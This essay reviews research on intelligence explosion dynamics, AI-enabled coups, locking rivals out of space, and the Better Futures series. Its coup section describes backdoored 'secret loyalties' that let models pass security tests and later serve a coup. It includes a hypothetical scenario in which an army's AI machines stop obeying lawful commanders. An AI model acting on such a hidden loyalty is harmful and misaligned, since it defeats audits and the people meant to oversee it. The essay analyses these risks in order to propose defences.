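Human learning shows that such a method can exist, but it gives little indication of how soon anyone will find it. The essay's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that superhuman AI researchers would soon be superhuman lawyers or managers. It is a weaker reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion could begin, because AI companies can give their systems plenty of practice at AI research.

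### Why the time round the loop matters

Training a leading model can take months, and this delay could hold back an explosion even if *r* were high. Eth and Davidson reply that companies could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. With a 30-fold gain, they could train a model in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left to improve it. If the first training run takes two months and each later one takes 90% as long as the last, any number of runs fits into 20 months. If each takes 75% as long, they fit into eight months. Davidson estimated that retraining would make the period between full automation and strongly superhuman AI up to three times as long. But efficiency gains used to shorten training cannot also make AI researchers more productive, and Eth and Davidson concede that companies may be unable to keep *r* above 1 while shortening every run.

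*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) focuses on the delay before each new AI system can help build the next. In the simple model, any *r* above 1 takes software to infinity by a fixed date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this, and most treat it as a sign that the model stops working before then. He wanted to know what such growth would require, because real AI does not improve continuously. Companies must design, train and deploy a system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

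Each trip adds a finite amount of ability, so reaching infinity by a given date would take infinitely many trips before that date. Ord proved that this happens only if two conditions both hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- The gains in ability add up to more than any finite amount.

Generation times of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ of a year and so on add up to two years. Times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but too slowly, so their total grows without limit. Larger gains per generation cannot make up for this. AI that became a billion times more capable every two months would still have finite ability on any date.

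In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case that meets both conditions. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. The infinite series of doublings takes four years in total.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that real generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops, such as an AI rewriting the instructions and tools around itself, take only seconds, but he expects the gains from these to run out unless the underlying model also improves. Better pretraining takes months, and a new way of making chips can take decades. He therefore finds it plausible that growth in an explosion would accelerate while AI shortened the loop, settle at a fast but steady exponential rate once the loop could get no shorter, and level off as AI approached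 some limit on its abilities.

This is an important correction to the mathematics, but only a little reassuring. If the loop always took two weeks, never getting shorter, and each pass only doubled software performance, growth would be exponential and never become infinite, but software would still improve about 67 million-fold in a year. Ord stresses that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade's progress every year. In a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin (2026), he went further than his theorem and said that AI improving itself probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, although he did not rule it out.

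According to the paper, steadily rising growth rates are compatible with less extreme paths as well as with an explosion towards infinity, but many people would conclude that an explosion had begun if AI's monthly growth rate rose from 10% to 20% and then 30%. Small differences in *r* or in the generation time can completely change the outcome, and the available measurements are too noisy to detect them. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) adds that the standard equations do not show how early an observer could distinguish acceleration from steady exponential growth. Ord suggests that governments could require leading companies to report their generation times.

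### What the measurements show

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that time horizons on METR's mostly software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. The time horizon in March 2025 was about an hour, while the best public models in the 2026 report reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

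The doubling time has roughly halved since early 2025. The early stages of an intelligence explosion would look like this, but researchers can't calculate *r* from the doubling time alone. They would also need to know how much labour and computing went into the improvement, and companies have greatly increased both.

Ord also warns that time horizons could become infinite without AI becoming infinitely capable. A model that never made a mistake on the kinds of tasks METR uses would have an unlimited time horizon, even if it learned slowly from new experience or lacked creativity. He compares the measure to the average time a machine runs before it breaks down, which measures the machine's reliability but indicates little about what else it could do.

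*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) bears more directly on the dispute over computing. The test measures how well a model chooses experiments, a skill that researchers often call taste. Models designed experiments and drew conclusions for eight open-ended AI research tasks, and the same coding agent ran the experiments for every model. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and compared each model with the best human attempt at each task. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best experts, and models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

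This is direct evidence that better thinking can replace some computing. On tasks like these, a lab with a fixed number of chips could learn more than twice as much by letting the model choose the experiments. If efficiency kept doubling at that rate, a shortage of chips would matter much less than Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate suggests.

But Jaffe and Sherburn chose the eight problems, so their results do not show whether AI can decide which problems are worth studying. The results also do not show whether lessons from small experiments hold for the largest models, the main point on which Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ. A model can improve quickly until it is choosing nearly the best possible experiments, after which only more computing power would help.

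### Patel and Erdil in November 2026

Informed people still draw very different conclusions from this evidence. Earlier in 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected superintelligence to be at least most of a decade away. According to *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, he had argued that an intelligence explosion would have to be "broadly deployed", with AI learning from work across the economy. On 13 November he said in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he had changed his mind and now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

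A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics, which is strong evidence that AI can quickly go from helping experts to outperforming them. It is less clear that AI research will follow the same course, because checking a proof takes little compute, while the only way to check an idea about training large models may be to train one.

Two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a more cautious forecast on Patel's podcast, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process*, a LessWrong post about research with a fixed supply of chips, attributes much of the earlier disagreement between Erdil and the AI Futures Project to a quantity that nobody can yet measure.

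Erdil still gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, just over two years after the debate.

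## How a small group could use AI to seize power, research since April 2025

If one company's AI began to improve much faster than its rivals', the few people in charge of it could soon have abilities nobody else could match. MacAskill and Moorhouse had listed concentration of power among their grand challenges. A month later, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* that once AI is more broadly capable than people, a very small group or even one person could use it to seize power in a country, including an established democracy.

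### Why coups have needed many people

Anyone trying to overthrow a government needs officers to pass on orders, soldiers to carry them out, and afterwards officials, engineers and workers to keep the country running, and any of these people can refuse. When South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly, some commanders refused orders. Stefan Torges of Forethought writes in *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026) that their refusal probably prevented a greater catastrophe.

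Civilians can also refuse to cooperate. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson said that coups can fail for this reason, and gave an example from Ghana.

A plot is less likely to succeed if it needs more people to join. If it needs twenty officers, and each decides independently with an 80% chance of joining, the chance that all twenty join is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. If the plot needs only one officer, who commands machines that always obey, the chance is 80%. Real officers watch one another, so support for a coup can build or collapse quickly. But plotters still have to approach many people, any of whom might warn the government.

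AI could remove this check by doing work that used to require human supporters. An obedient AI system has no relatives in the crowd and does not fear a trial if the coup fails. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that plotters could subvert the existing army or build a military force of their own. An elected leader could also use AI to dismantle the checks on their power gradually, without any fighting.

### AI staff and soldiers openly loyal to a leader

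The most straightforward danger is that a leader replaces people with AI systems that openly obey only that leader. This requires AI that can do the work of soldiers or officials, a government that deploys it so widely that the remaining people can't stop it, and a command structure that lets one person direct it. The command structure depends more on institutions than on technology, since the same drone could be trained to obey the president unconditionally or only within the law.

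Heads of state and senior commanders are best placed to seize power with AI, because they already have lawful authority over the people AI would replace. They may not be planning a coup when they start automating. If a rival country automates its army, generals have a good military reason to do the same. Each purchase can be sensible even though together they leave nobody able to refuse an order.

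Civilian government could change in a similar way. Torges points out that large bureaucracies have always limited leaders by being slow. AI could remove that delay, and cheap data processing could let a government prosecute its political enemies on an unprecedented scale. A leader might then win every later election without using military force.

The main safeguard is to make these systems put the law above their commander's wishes, and to stop any one person from commanding enough of them to take over. But a system that refuses unlawful orders must judge which orders are unlawful, often using information from the person giving them, and a mistaken refusal could get people killed in a war.

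### Secret loyalties

A secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve one person or group against its stated purpose. Every copy of a compromised model has the same loyalty, whereas a spy agency has to recruit its agents one at a time. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar give the example of military robots that pass their security tests and later carry out a coup.

For this to work, someone must influence the AI's training without colleagues noticing, and the loyalty must survive later training and testing. Institutions must then trust the AI with real power. Leaders of AI projects are the most likely to try this, because they control the training and can decide who sees the records. A foreign government or a rogue employee might also try, but they would have to deceive the company as well as its customers.

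Automating AI research makes the problem worse because it leaves fewer employees in a position to notice tampering. If AI systems build their own successors, a compromised system might also pass its loyalty on to them.

Audits are the most direct defence. An auditor who only watches how a model behaves can miss a secret loyalty that doesn't show up in tests, so auditors also need records of how the developer trained the model and who made each change. Governments can also protect themselves by buying from several independent suppliers. If three companies each provide a third of an army's AI, tampering at one leaves the other two-thirds unaffected. That protection disappears if all three build on the same underlying model, or if one company is so far ahead that the government buys only from it.

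### Exclusive access to superhuman abilities

Even an AI system without any special loyalty could help a coup if only a few people could use it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are most concerned about weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyberattacks. If only one group had superhuman help in all of these, it could increase its power until a coup was possible.

The danger requires a large lead over other developers, a small circle of users, and little monitoring of what they do. Senior people in an AI company or a government could meet all three conditions. They might have honest reasons for restricting access, since a model that is excellent at hacking is dangerous to release. Outsiders could therefore have trouble telling a responsible security policy from the first stage of a power grab.

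According to Torges, a recent US executive order already gives parts of the government privileged access to frontier models, for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. At the pace METR measured in November 2026, the length of tasks AI can complete grows by about a fifth in 30 days. If progress became ten times faster, it would grow nearly sevenfold in the same period, so a rule that gives a modest advantage now could give a large one during an intelligence explosion.

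Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose sharing frontier systems with multiple stakeholders. A legislature, a court or an independent auditor with a comparable system would have a better chance of recognising what the people at the top were doing and resisting it.

### One scenario from start to finish

In a hypothetical democracy, one company has automated its AI research. Its newest model is far better than any rival's at finding weaknesses in computer systems, so the chief executive lets only a handful of colleagues use it. Regulators approve because wider access would be dangerous.

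Over the next year, AI systems take over the training of new models, and most of the engineers who understood the process leave. The chief executive secretly has the next model made loyal to him. Government inspectors test it with older, weaker tools and find nothing wrong.

Then a foreign rival starts deploying autonomous weapons in large numbers. The defence ministry wants to catch up, and only this company's model is good enough. Within a few years the model runs most of the army's vehicles and drones, and many government offices too.

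When parliament votes to break up the company, the army's machines stop obeying their lawful commanders. The remaining soldiers are too few to intervene. Workers go on strike, but the ports, power stations and tax offices keep running without them, and parliament has no way to enforce its vote.

This scenario requires a long series of failures. One engineer with access to the training records might have exposed the plan. If a competitor had been only a few months behind, the ministry could have bought half its systems elsewhere. The model would also have to stay loyal to the chief executive through every later update, which nobody knows how to guarantee. But no stage depends on a large conspiracy, and nearly everyone involved acts for ordinary reasons.

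### What developers and governments could do

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI developers to design and enforce rules against misuse, share access to their systems and audit them for secret loyalties. They want governments to set principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee frontier projects more closely and use several independent providers for critical systems.

Many of these measures restrain the same people who would have to adopt them. A company's rules against misuse do little if the chief executive can get an exception, and a president determined to seize power will first try to remove any limits on military AI.

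Early rules could still help, because few people set out to become dictators. Some leaders would consider it only if an easy opportunity appeared, and safeguards make those opportunities rarer. Removing a safeguard can also alert other people, especially if the rule is public and several institutions enforce it. Leaders also have a reason to accept limits while nobody knows who will come out ahead, as the racing countries do in MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument.

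### Torges's proposals for government use of AI

Torges concentrates on the military, intelligence, surveillance and punitive law enforcement, which are powers that only governments have. The US government has reportedly used Claude in its raid to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and to help choose targets in Iran. Companies are badly placed to police such uses because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data. Legislatures often lack the access and expertise to do so.

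He therefore wants legislators to write rules for government AI into law. In the United States, only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons, and the government could rescind it at any time. A law could limit how much autonomous force one person can command, require several people to authorise certain operations, or restrict where the weapons work. General-purpose AI in the military has no specific rules, although it might eventually command battalions.

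Another proposal is "law-following AI", in which developers would train government systems to obey the law as well as their instructions. Researchers would first have to decide which laws such a system should follow and how it should judge whether an action is likely to break them. Torges thinks such rules could realistically pass, because Congress has to pass defence and intelligence bills every year and adding provisions to them is easier than passing a separate law.

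To help enforce the rules, Torges wants agencies to keep comprehensive logs of their AI use as federal records, and to have software report suspicious behaviour to a court or congressional committee. He would let national security whistleblowers speak to Congress, and give Congress's audit office more capacity to inspect military AI. He also wants legislators and judges to use AI themselves, because otherwise they could not keep up with the agencies they oversee.

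AI could make some of this oversight easier. Torges notes that AI systems are in principle much easier to audit than officials, because they reason in writing and automatically create records that other AI systems can check. This is an advantage as long as the written reasoning reflects what the system is actually doing and the agency cannot withhold or edit the logs.

Torges's third area is the model spec, a developer's written statement of how its AI should behave. Specs for government use should rule out helping to overthrow the civilian government, but it is hard to define which requests a model should refuse. A model that refused too often would be useless in an emergency, and one that accepted any official explanation would be easy to deceive. Torges wants researchers to work through many difficult cases and build public support for a minimal set of limits. He also wants better tests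 of whether government AI systems are honest, lawful and hard to manipulate.

Outside government, he suggests a watchdog to track official uses of AI and a coalition of AI researchers who pledge not to work on certain applications. He models the coalition on the Federation of American Scientists, which Manhattan Project contributors founded in 1945 and which supported civilian control of atomic energy. He admits that outside monitoring may be hardest in classified work, where it could matter most.

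Torges takes seriously the risk that his rules would slow AI adoption and weaken democracies against foreign competitors. Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* argues that the US government needs to adopt AI quickly and safely, partly because a government that falls behind may later automate in a rush. Hiring technical experts would help it do both. Requiring several officials to approve each operation would be harder to reconcile with speed, so it makes most sense for the few uses of force that could decide who governs.

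### Whether one country could lock others out of space

AI might also help one country dominate all the others. MacAskill and Moorhouse had warned that the first country to build large-scale industry in space could do this. *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?* (Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse, 2026) examines whether that country could keep everyone else out of space. One way would be to control launches, since rivals' rockets must all leave from Earth.

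Soft lock-out means taking scarce assets, such as the best orbits or sites on the Moon, so that rivals have to pay more to enter. Stone and colleagues estimate that this would add $49–73 billion to the cost of a comparable presence in space. That is only 5–7% of a project costing about $1 trillion, and would hardly deter a country able to spend that much.

Hard lock-out means using force, for example with satellites that shoot down rockets as they take off. Stone and colleagues estimate from existing launch and hardware costs that such a system would cost $150–390 billion to set up and $0.6–1.6 trillion over 20 years. The longer-term cost is about four times the initial one, equivalent to replacing everything every five years. The United States could afford it, since its planned missile defence system, Golden Dome, has similar capabilities and an estimated 20-year cost of about $1.2 trillion.

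A country that could afford the system might still fail to keep others out. Rivals could launch many rockets at once, attack the satellites or threaten war on Earth. The estimate covers only today's fixed launch sites, so new or mobile ones could raise the cost. Stone and colleagues divide the possible outcomes into three cases.

| Case | Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Power in space mostly reflects existing power on Earth | About 10% |
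| Serious | Growth in space gives the first mover a big lead, but a well-resourced rival could still catch up | About 85% |
| Decisive | Hard lock-out lets the first mover dominate everyone else | About 5% |

The cost estimates come from prices, but the probabilities are the researchers' judgement of how likely each case is. The 85% is the probability of a case in which most of the lead comes from the growth of industry in space and lock-out adds only a little, so it is not the chance that lock-out works.

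One way to check the 5% is to multiply three probabilities. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a leading country attempts hard lock-out, a 40% chance that it can keep rivals out for long enough, and a 30% chance that its space industry then outgrows the rest of the world. The result is about 5%. If the chance of an attempt is only 10%, the result is about 1%. In Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance* (2026), Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but hold back from using it.

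FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) traces proposals for interceptors in space back to a 1961 Air Force programme, and describes Golden Dome as more or less a return to Brilliant Pebbles, a scheme that grew out of Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme. Neither the 1961 programme nor Brilliant Pebbles put a working defence into orbit. Their failure is also a reason for caution about the technology, but only a weak one, because rockets have since become much cheaper.

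A surprise attack might not be decisive either. The United States announced in September 2026 that it had weapons in orbit. *The myth of the space Pearl Harbor* (Gilbert, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) argues that advantage in space will depend on an industry that can sustain launches through a long fight. If so, a quick lock-out is less plausible, but whoever can launch the most has an advantage. Forethought's podcast discusses why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. SpaceX would then control most of the world's access to space, so its owners and the officials who direct it could matter as much as the country.

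Domination may also be possible without space. In the discussion of *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an EA Forum post, one participant suggested that a huge advantage in intelligence on Earth could defeat even a rival that had surrounded the Sun with solar collectors. A country with that advantage would have little need to shoot down rockets.

### Whether to share powerful AI widely

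Sharing AI makes a coup harder, but it also gives dangerous abilities to more people. In *Locked Down*, Leicht describes how safeguards that make Anthropic's Fable model refuse dangerous requests eventually satisfied the US administration. The same approach fails for models that anyone can download, because users can train the safeguards out. Leicht expects security officials to raise similar objections to other kinds of access.

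The conflict between preventing exclusive control and preventing misuse is less severe than it appears, because the two dangers depend on different numbers of users. A handful of independent institutions with access may be enough to prevent exclusive control. Misuse becomes likely when access is so broad that it includes the rare person who wants to cause mass harm. If one person in a million would do so, 1,000 users have about a 0.1% chance of including such a person, while ten million users would probably include about ten.

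Most of the benefit of sharing access therefore comes from the first few institutions, while opening it to everyone creates most of the risk of misuse. This supports giving legislatures, courts, independent auditors and several competing companies access to the strongest systems before the general public. Developers could also share some abilities more freely than others, since a court needs help analysing evidence but not designing weapons.

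Limited sharing has its own problems. Each extra organisation that holds the model gives foreign governments another place to steal it from. The chosen institutions might all answer to the same political party and so provide little check on its leader. If sharing means several companies building superintelligence at once, the least careful of them might lose control of its system. Limited sharing looks better than either extreme, but nobody has shown how to keep a determined government from manipulating the choice of recipients.

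### Whether human takeover is likelier or worse than AI takeover

In The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson discusses an estimated 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup over the next 30 years. Torges considers the misuse of government AI about as important as misalignment, with far fewer people working on it. These are informed guesses, because no one has staged such a coup and there is no comparable event from which to calculate a rate.

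Another difference between the two kinds of takeover is that a human one requires AI that obeys, while an AI takeover happens because the system doesn't. Better methods for making AI follow instructions would therefore reduce the risk of an AI takeover but could help a would-be dictator. Training systems to respect the law as well as their users would reduce both risks, if it worked.

Commenters on LessWrong's copy of *AI-enabled coups* debated how the risks of human takeover and AI takeover affect each other. If AI seized a country for somebody and then handed over power as instructed, that would be evidence that alignment was working. But one participant thought that an attempted coup would also make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power for themselves, because the plotters would have to trust the AI with weapons and institutions and could not easily bring in other people to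 supervise it. That risk gives even a ruthless leader a reason to hesitate.

Whether a human or an AI takeover would be worse depends mostly on what the winner wanted. A human ruler would probably keep at least some people alive and would share some ordinary human values, whereas a misaligned AI might have no use for people. But people who seize power by force may be unusually vindictive or cruel, and AI could keep their regime in place long after they die. If misaligned AI would probably kill everyone, AI takeover seems worse on average, although the cruellest human regimes could be worse than extinction.

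### What evidence could compare the three mechanisms

Davidson's 10% estimate does not indicate whether open loyalty, secret loyalty or exclusive access is the greatest danger. Researchers could learn more about each before any coup happens.

Historians could study why past coups failed. If most failed because subordinates refused to take part, replacing them with AI would remove a great deal of protection. It would matter more whether one person could command all the AI systems if most coups failed because other army units fought back. Governments could also publish how much of their military force can operate without soldiers, and how many people must approve its use.

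Secret loyalties are easier to study by experiment. One team could train a set of models, giving some a harmless hidden loyalty, and another team could try to identify those models. Repeating the test with stronger models would show whether auditors could still detect the loyalties. A high success rate would be reassuring only about the kinds of loyalty the first team had thought to plant.

To show how exclusive access is, companies could report how long they use their best models internally before anyone outside gets them, how many people can use versions without safeguards, and how far ahead those models are. A lead that grew from three months to a year while the number of users shrank would be a clear warning.

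These measurements would not show how many leaders would try to seize power if they could. But many leaders have turned lawful command of an army or a government against the constitution, while there is no example of an AI system with a secret loyalty carrying out a coup. Open loyalty also needs no technical deception and could develop through a series of ordinary purchases. Open loyalty therefore looks like the most likely of the three for now, although that could change if one developer gained a large lead or auditors repeatedly failed to find planted loyalties.

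## Aiming for a very good future as well as survival, research since August 2025

Even if people prevented coups, AI takeovers and extinction, they might still decide badly what to do with the future. In August 2025 William MacAskill published Forethought's *Better Futures*, five essays and a supplement on how to improve the futures in which humanity survives. Fin Moorhouse co-wrote the second and third essays, and Philip Trammell co-wrote the supplement. The series develops the half of Forethought's agenda on near-best futures.

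### Survival multiplied by flourishing

MacAskill and Trammell set out the model behind the series in Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025). In this model, the expected value of the future is roughly *S* × *F*. *S*, or Surviving, is the probability that humanity avoids any catastrophe this century that would destroy nearly all the future's value, such as extinction. *F*, or Flourishing, is the expected value of the future if it does.

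The scale for *F* runs from 0 for extinction to 1 for the best feasible future, which people would reach only if things went exceptionally well. A future is worth 0.5 if it is as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction.

In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill uses an *S* of 0.8 and an *F* of 0.1, which are close to his own views. These give an expected value of 0.08. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise it to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making every surviving future ideal would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, or 36 times as much. Raising *F* from 0.1 to 0.125 would be worth as much as removing all the risk.

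In general, the gain from ending all risk is (1 − *S*) × *F*, and the gain from perfecting the surviving futures is *S* × (1 − *F*). The second gain is larger whenever *S* is greater than *F*.

| Chance of survival (*S*) | Value if humanity survives (*F*) | Gain from ending all risk | Gain from ideal futures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 9,801 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
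| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 2.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.44 |

MacAskill gives ratios of 36, 361 and 9,801. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely would get a ratio closer to 2.25, and someone who expects survivors to do well would get one below 1. The result therefore depends heavily on how likely catastrophe is and how well survivors would do, and nobody can measure either.

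MacAskill thinks the model may overstate the value of survival, because a world that only just avoids catastrophe is probably badly coordinated and would have a less valuable future. If such futures were worth half as much as others, ending all risk would gain only 0.01, and the ratio would double to 72.

Nobody can completely solve either problem, so comparing small improvements is more useful than these ratios for deciding where an extra researcher should work. With an *S* of 0.8 and an *F* of 0.1, raising *S* by one percentage point adds 0.001 to the expected value, while raising *F* by one point adds 0.008. Work on survival is the better choice if the same effort would raise *S* by more than eight times as many percentage points as it would raise *F*.

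MacAskill thinks flourishing is more neglected than survival, because nearly everyone already wants to avoid dying in a catastrophe, but that it is probably harder to influence. He concludes that the two deserve similar priority. He went further in Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, where he announced the series and suggested that flourishing should perhaps be the main focus.

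### Whether very good futures are a narrow target

The case for a low *F* begins with Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), where MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that very few of the futures people might create come close to the best. They imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who live as they like, settle their disputes peacefully and look after nature.

Such a future could contain a terrible mistake that its inhabitants never noticed, even though most people would consider it a triumph. They might own conscious software as people own programs today. Or they might give digital beings the vote, handing control to a population that grows much faster than their own. They might fill other planets with beings who feel constant bliss but have no friendships or knowledge, which would be wonderful if conscious experience is all that matters, but nearly worthless if other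 things matter more.

Such moral mistakes are plausible, since slavery and the subjugation of women seemed normal in most societies that practised them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think suffering on factory farms today may cancel most or all of the gains in human wellbeing.

They suggest that the value of the future may be a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, so a very low score on one makes the whole product low. In their illustration, five independent factors each take a random value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, so their product averages 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. A future at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48, and only about 1.5% of futures score at least half that.

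The assumption of independence makes a large difference. A society wise enough to treat digital beings well would probably make other decisions well too. If all five factors always had the same value as each other, the average product would be about 0.17, and about 13% of futures would reach half the value of the best.

The EA Forum essay *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* takes the model in the other direction by supposing there are hundreds of factors. The average future might then be 10⁻²⁰ times as good as a near-best one, and even nearly hopeless work on flourishing would be more important than work on survival. This follows from the model, but it is a better reason to distrust the model than to abandon work on survival, because the answer then depends almost entirely on how many separate factors somebody lists.

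How narrow the target is also depends on how value grows with resources. On a linear view, twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value. Humanity could eventually affect about 20 billion galaxies, so a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what was possible. Humanity would also have to use those galaxies well, because a few ways of using resources are probably far better than all the others.

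Many people find this fanatical and think value must have an upper limit that a common-sense utopia could nearly reach. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that most views with a limit are just as demanding.

| How value grows | What a mostly great future requires | Problem with the view |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to resources | Nearly every reachable galaxy, put to almost exactly the best use | It prefers a tiny chance of the best future to a guaranteed common-sense utopia |
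| Up to a limit on the value of the whole universe | Much the same | Much the same |
| Up to a limit on what humanity adds, with good and bad things counted separately | Almost nothing bad anywhere, since one bad star system in 10²² could be too many | A single flaw can outweigh an otherwise perfect universe |
| Up to a limit on what humanity adds, after subtracting bad things from good | A civilisation with clearly more good than bad | A tiny change in a vast balance can turn a future no better than extinction into a near-best one |

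A limit on the value of the whole universe helps little, because there may be vast numbers of alien civilisations, in which case humanity can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range, value rises in almost a straight line, even if it eventually levels off. Similarly, a billionaire gets less from an extra dollar than a poor person does, but gets almost as much from the thousandth extra dollar as from the first.

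Only the view that subtracts bad things from good before applying a limit makes a mostly great future easy to reach, and MacAskill and Moorhouse consider it implausible. But their alternative implies that, if common-sense utopia is worth less than 0.5, people should prefer a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction to a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Someone who finds that absurd could reasonably accept an awkward theory to avoid it.

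People who are unsure which view is right also have to compare how much is at stake on each. Suppose someone gives equal weight to a linear view, on which common-sense utopia is worth almost nothing, and two limited views, on which it is worth 0.8. The average is about 0.53, assuming the difference in value between extinction and the best feasible future is the same on all three views. MacAskill and Moorhouse show that other assumptions can reverse the advice.

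They compare two plans. The cautious one has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious one has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. One way of comparing the views strongly favours caution and another favours ambition, so they draw no firm conclusion about which plan to choose.

Small fractions can also give a false impression of what a future would be like. Tremlett (2026), in *Better Futures Highlight Week*, invited EA Forum readers to ask Moorhouse questions in April. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warned against imagining that a future worth 0.00001 of the best one would be barren, since the present world with all its pain removed might be worth no more than that.

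### Whether people would agree on the best future or bargain towards it

People can hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether most people with power would come to agree on what is good and want to bring it about. A surprising number of people who read their drafts expected even a global dictator to do this.

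There are several reasons for optimism. People with very different beliefs already agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom. Attitudes to slavery, women and democracy have improved over the past few centuries. Much moral disagreement comes from factual mistakes or bad reasoning, which AI advisers could correct.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think these reasons are weak. Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may disappear once everyone has plenty and must decide what to do with it. Small differences in what people want could then lead them far apart, just as two people who leave the same spot in slightly different directions are close together after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles.

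Past moral change will also look like progress to people who grew up with its results. Much of it happened because mistreated people protested, but companies could design digital minds that never complain.

Extreme wealth might not make people much more altruistic, even though they would soon have all the comfort they could want. Billionaires today give away only about $50 billion a year, about 6% of what their roughly $16 trillion would earn at a 5% return. Some selfish wishes are also limitless, such as the wish to own more galaxies than a rival.

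MacAskill and Moorhouse's main argument is meant to hold whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, they may be so strange that people who learn them do not want to act on them. If there are none, nothing draws people with different starting points to the same conclusion. Even two people who agreed that only pleasure matters would still have to pick the same experiences as the best out of an astronomical number of possible ones.

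This argument holds only if the target is narrow. If a roughly right answer were nearly as good as the perfect one, rough agreement would be enough, and people might well reach it. Anyone who rejects the demanding view of value in *No Easy Eutopia* can be much more optimistic here too.

The two authors put more hope in compromise. For example, most people might want a common-sense utopia, while a small group wants as many happy lives as possible. If the majority keeps the Milky Way and the minority gets all the other galaxies, both groups get almost everything they want. Tomasik (2013) had argued similarly in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that rivals with different values can expect to do better by compromising than by fighting for total control.

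Compromise achieves much less when both groups always want more resources. If each wants all the galaxies for its own purpose but controls only half, each gets about half of what it wants, unless some use of the galaxies suits both. For example, people who value bliss and people who value wisdom could create beings who have both, but two religions that each demand exclusive worship could not combine their aims in this way.

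Bargaining can also encourage threats. Someone indifferent to animals could threaten to mistreat them unless an animal lover pays. If suffering counts for much more than happiness, carrying out even a few such threats could destroy most of the value of the future. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit they have not studied threats in depth. This is a serious gap, because they think that on most of the views they consider, the success of compromise depends on preventing threats.

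The people with the best values must also have something to bargain with. A handful of people who seized power would be less likely to include anyone with those values. An AI-enabled coup could therefore ruin the long-term future even if the new rulers kept everyone safe and prosperous.

These arguments changed MacAskill's estimate of *F*. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he put it below 1%. Some of the arguments for convergence and trade raised it to nearly 10%, and further analysis lowered it to between 5% and 10%. At 5%, with the same 80% chance of survival, the ratio rises from 36 to 76. The estimate is an informed guess, and its tenfold rise in about three years shows that little constrains it.

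### Why AI might make early choices last

People today may be unable to improve the distant future even if it is likely to be disappointing. Critics have long objected that the effects of present actions fade, though they often make an exception for extinction because it is permanent.

MacAskill replies in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that extinction is less exceptional than it seems. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would probably build a civilisation before Earth became uninhabitable. He also gives about even odds that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. If each of these had a 50% chance of happening, there would be a 75% chance that another civilisation would replace humanity. Preventing extinction would then be worth about 75% less than people usually assume, provided the replacements were as good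 as humanity on average.

An AI takeover is an even better example, because a misaligned AI would probably build its own civilisation. People who want to prevent this for the sake of the distant future must already believe that one civilisation can be predictably better than another. MacAskill sees no strong reason to make that judgement about humans and AI but not about two possible human governments.

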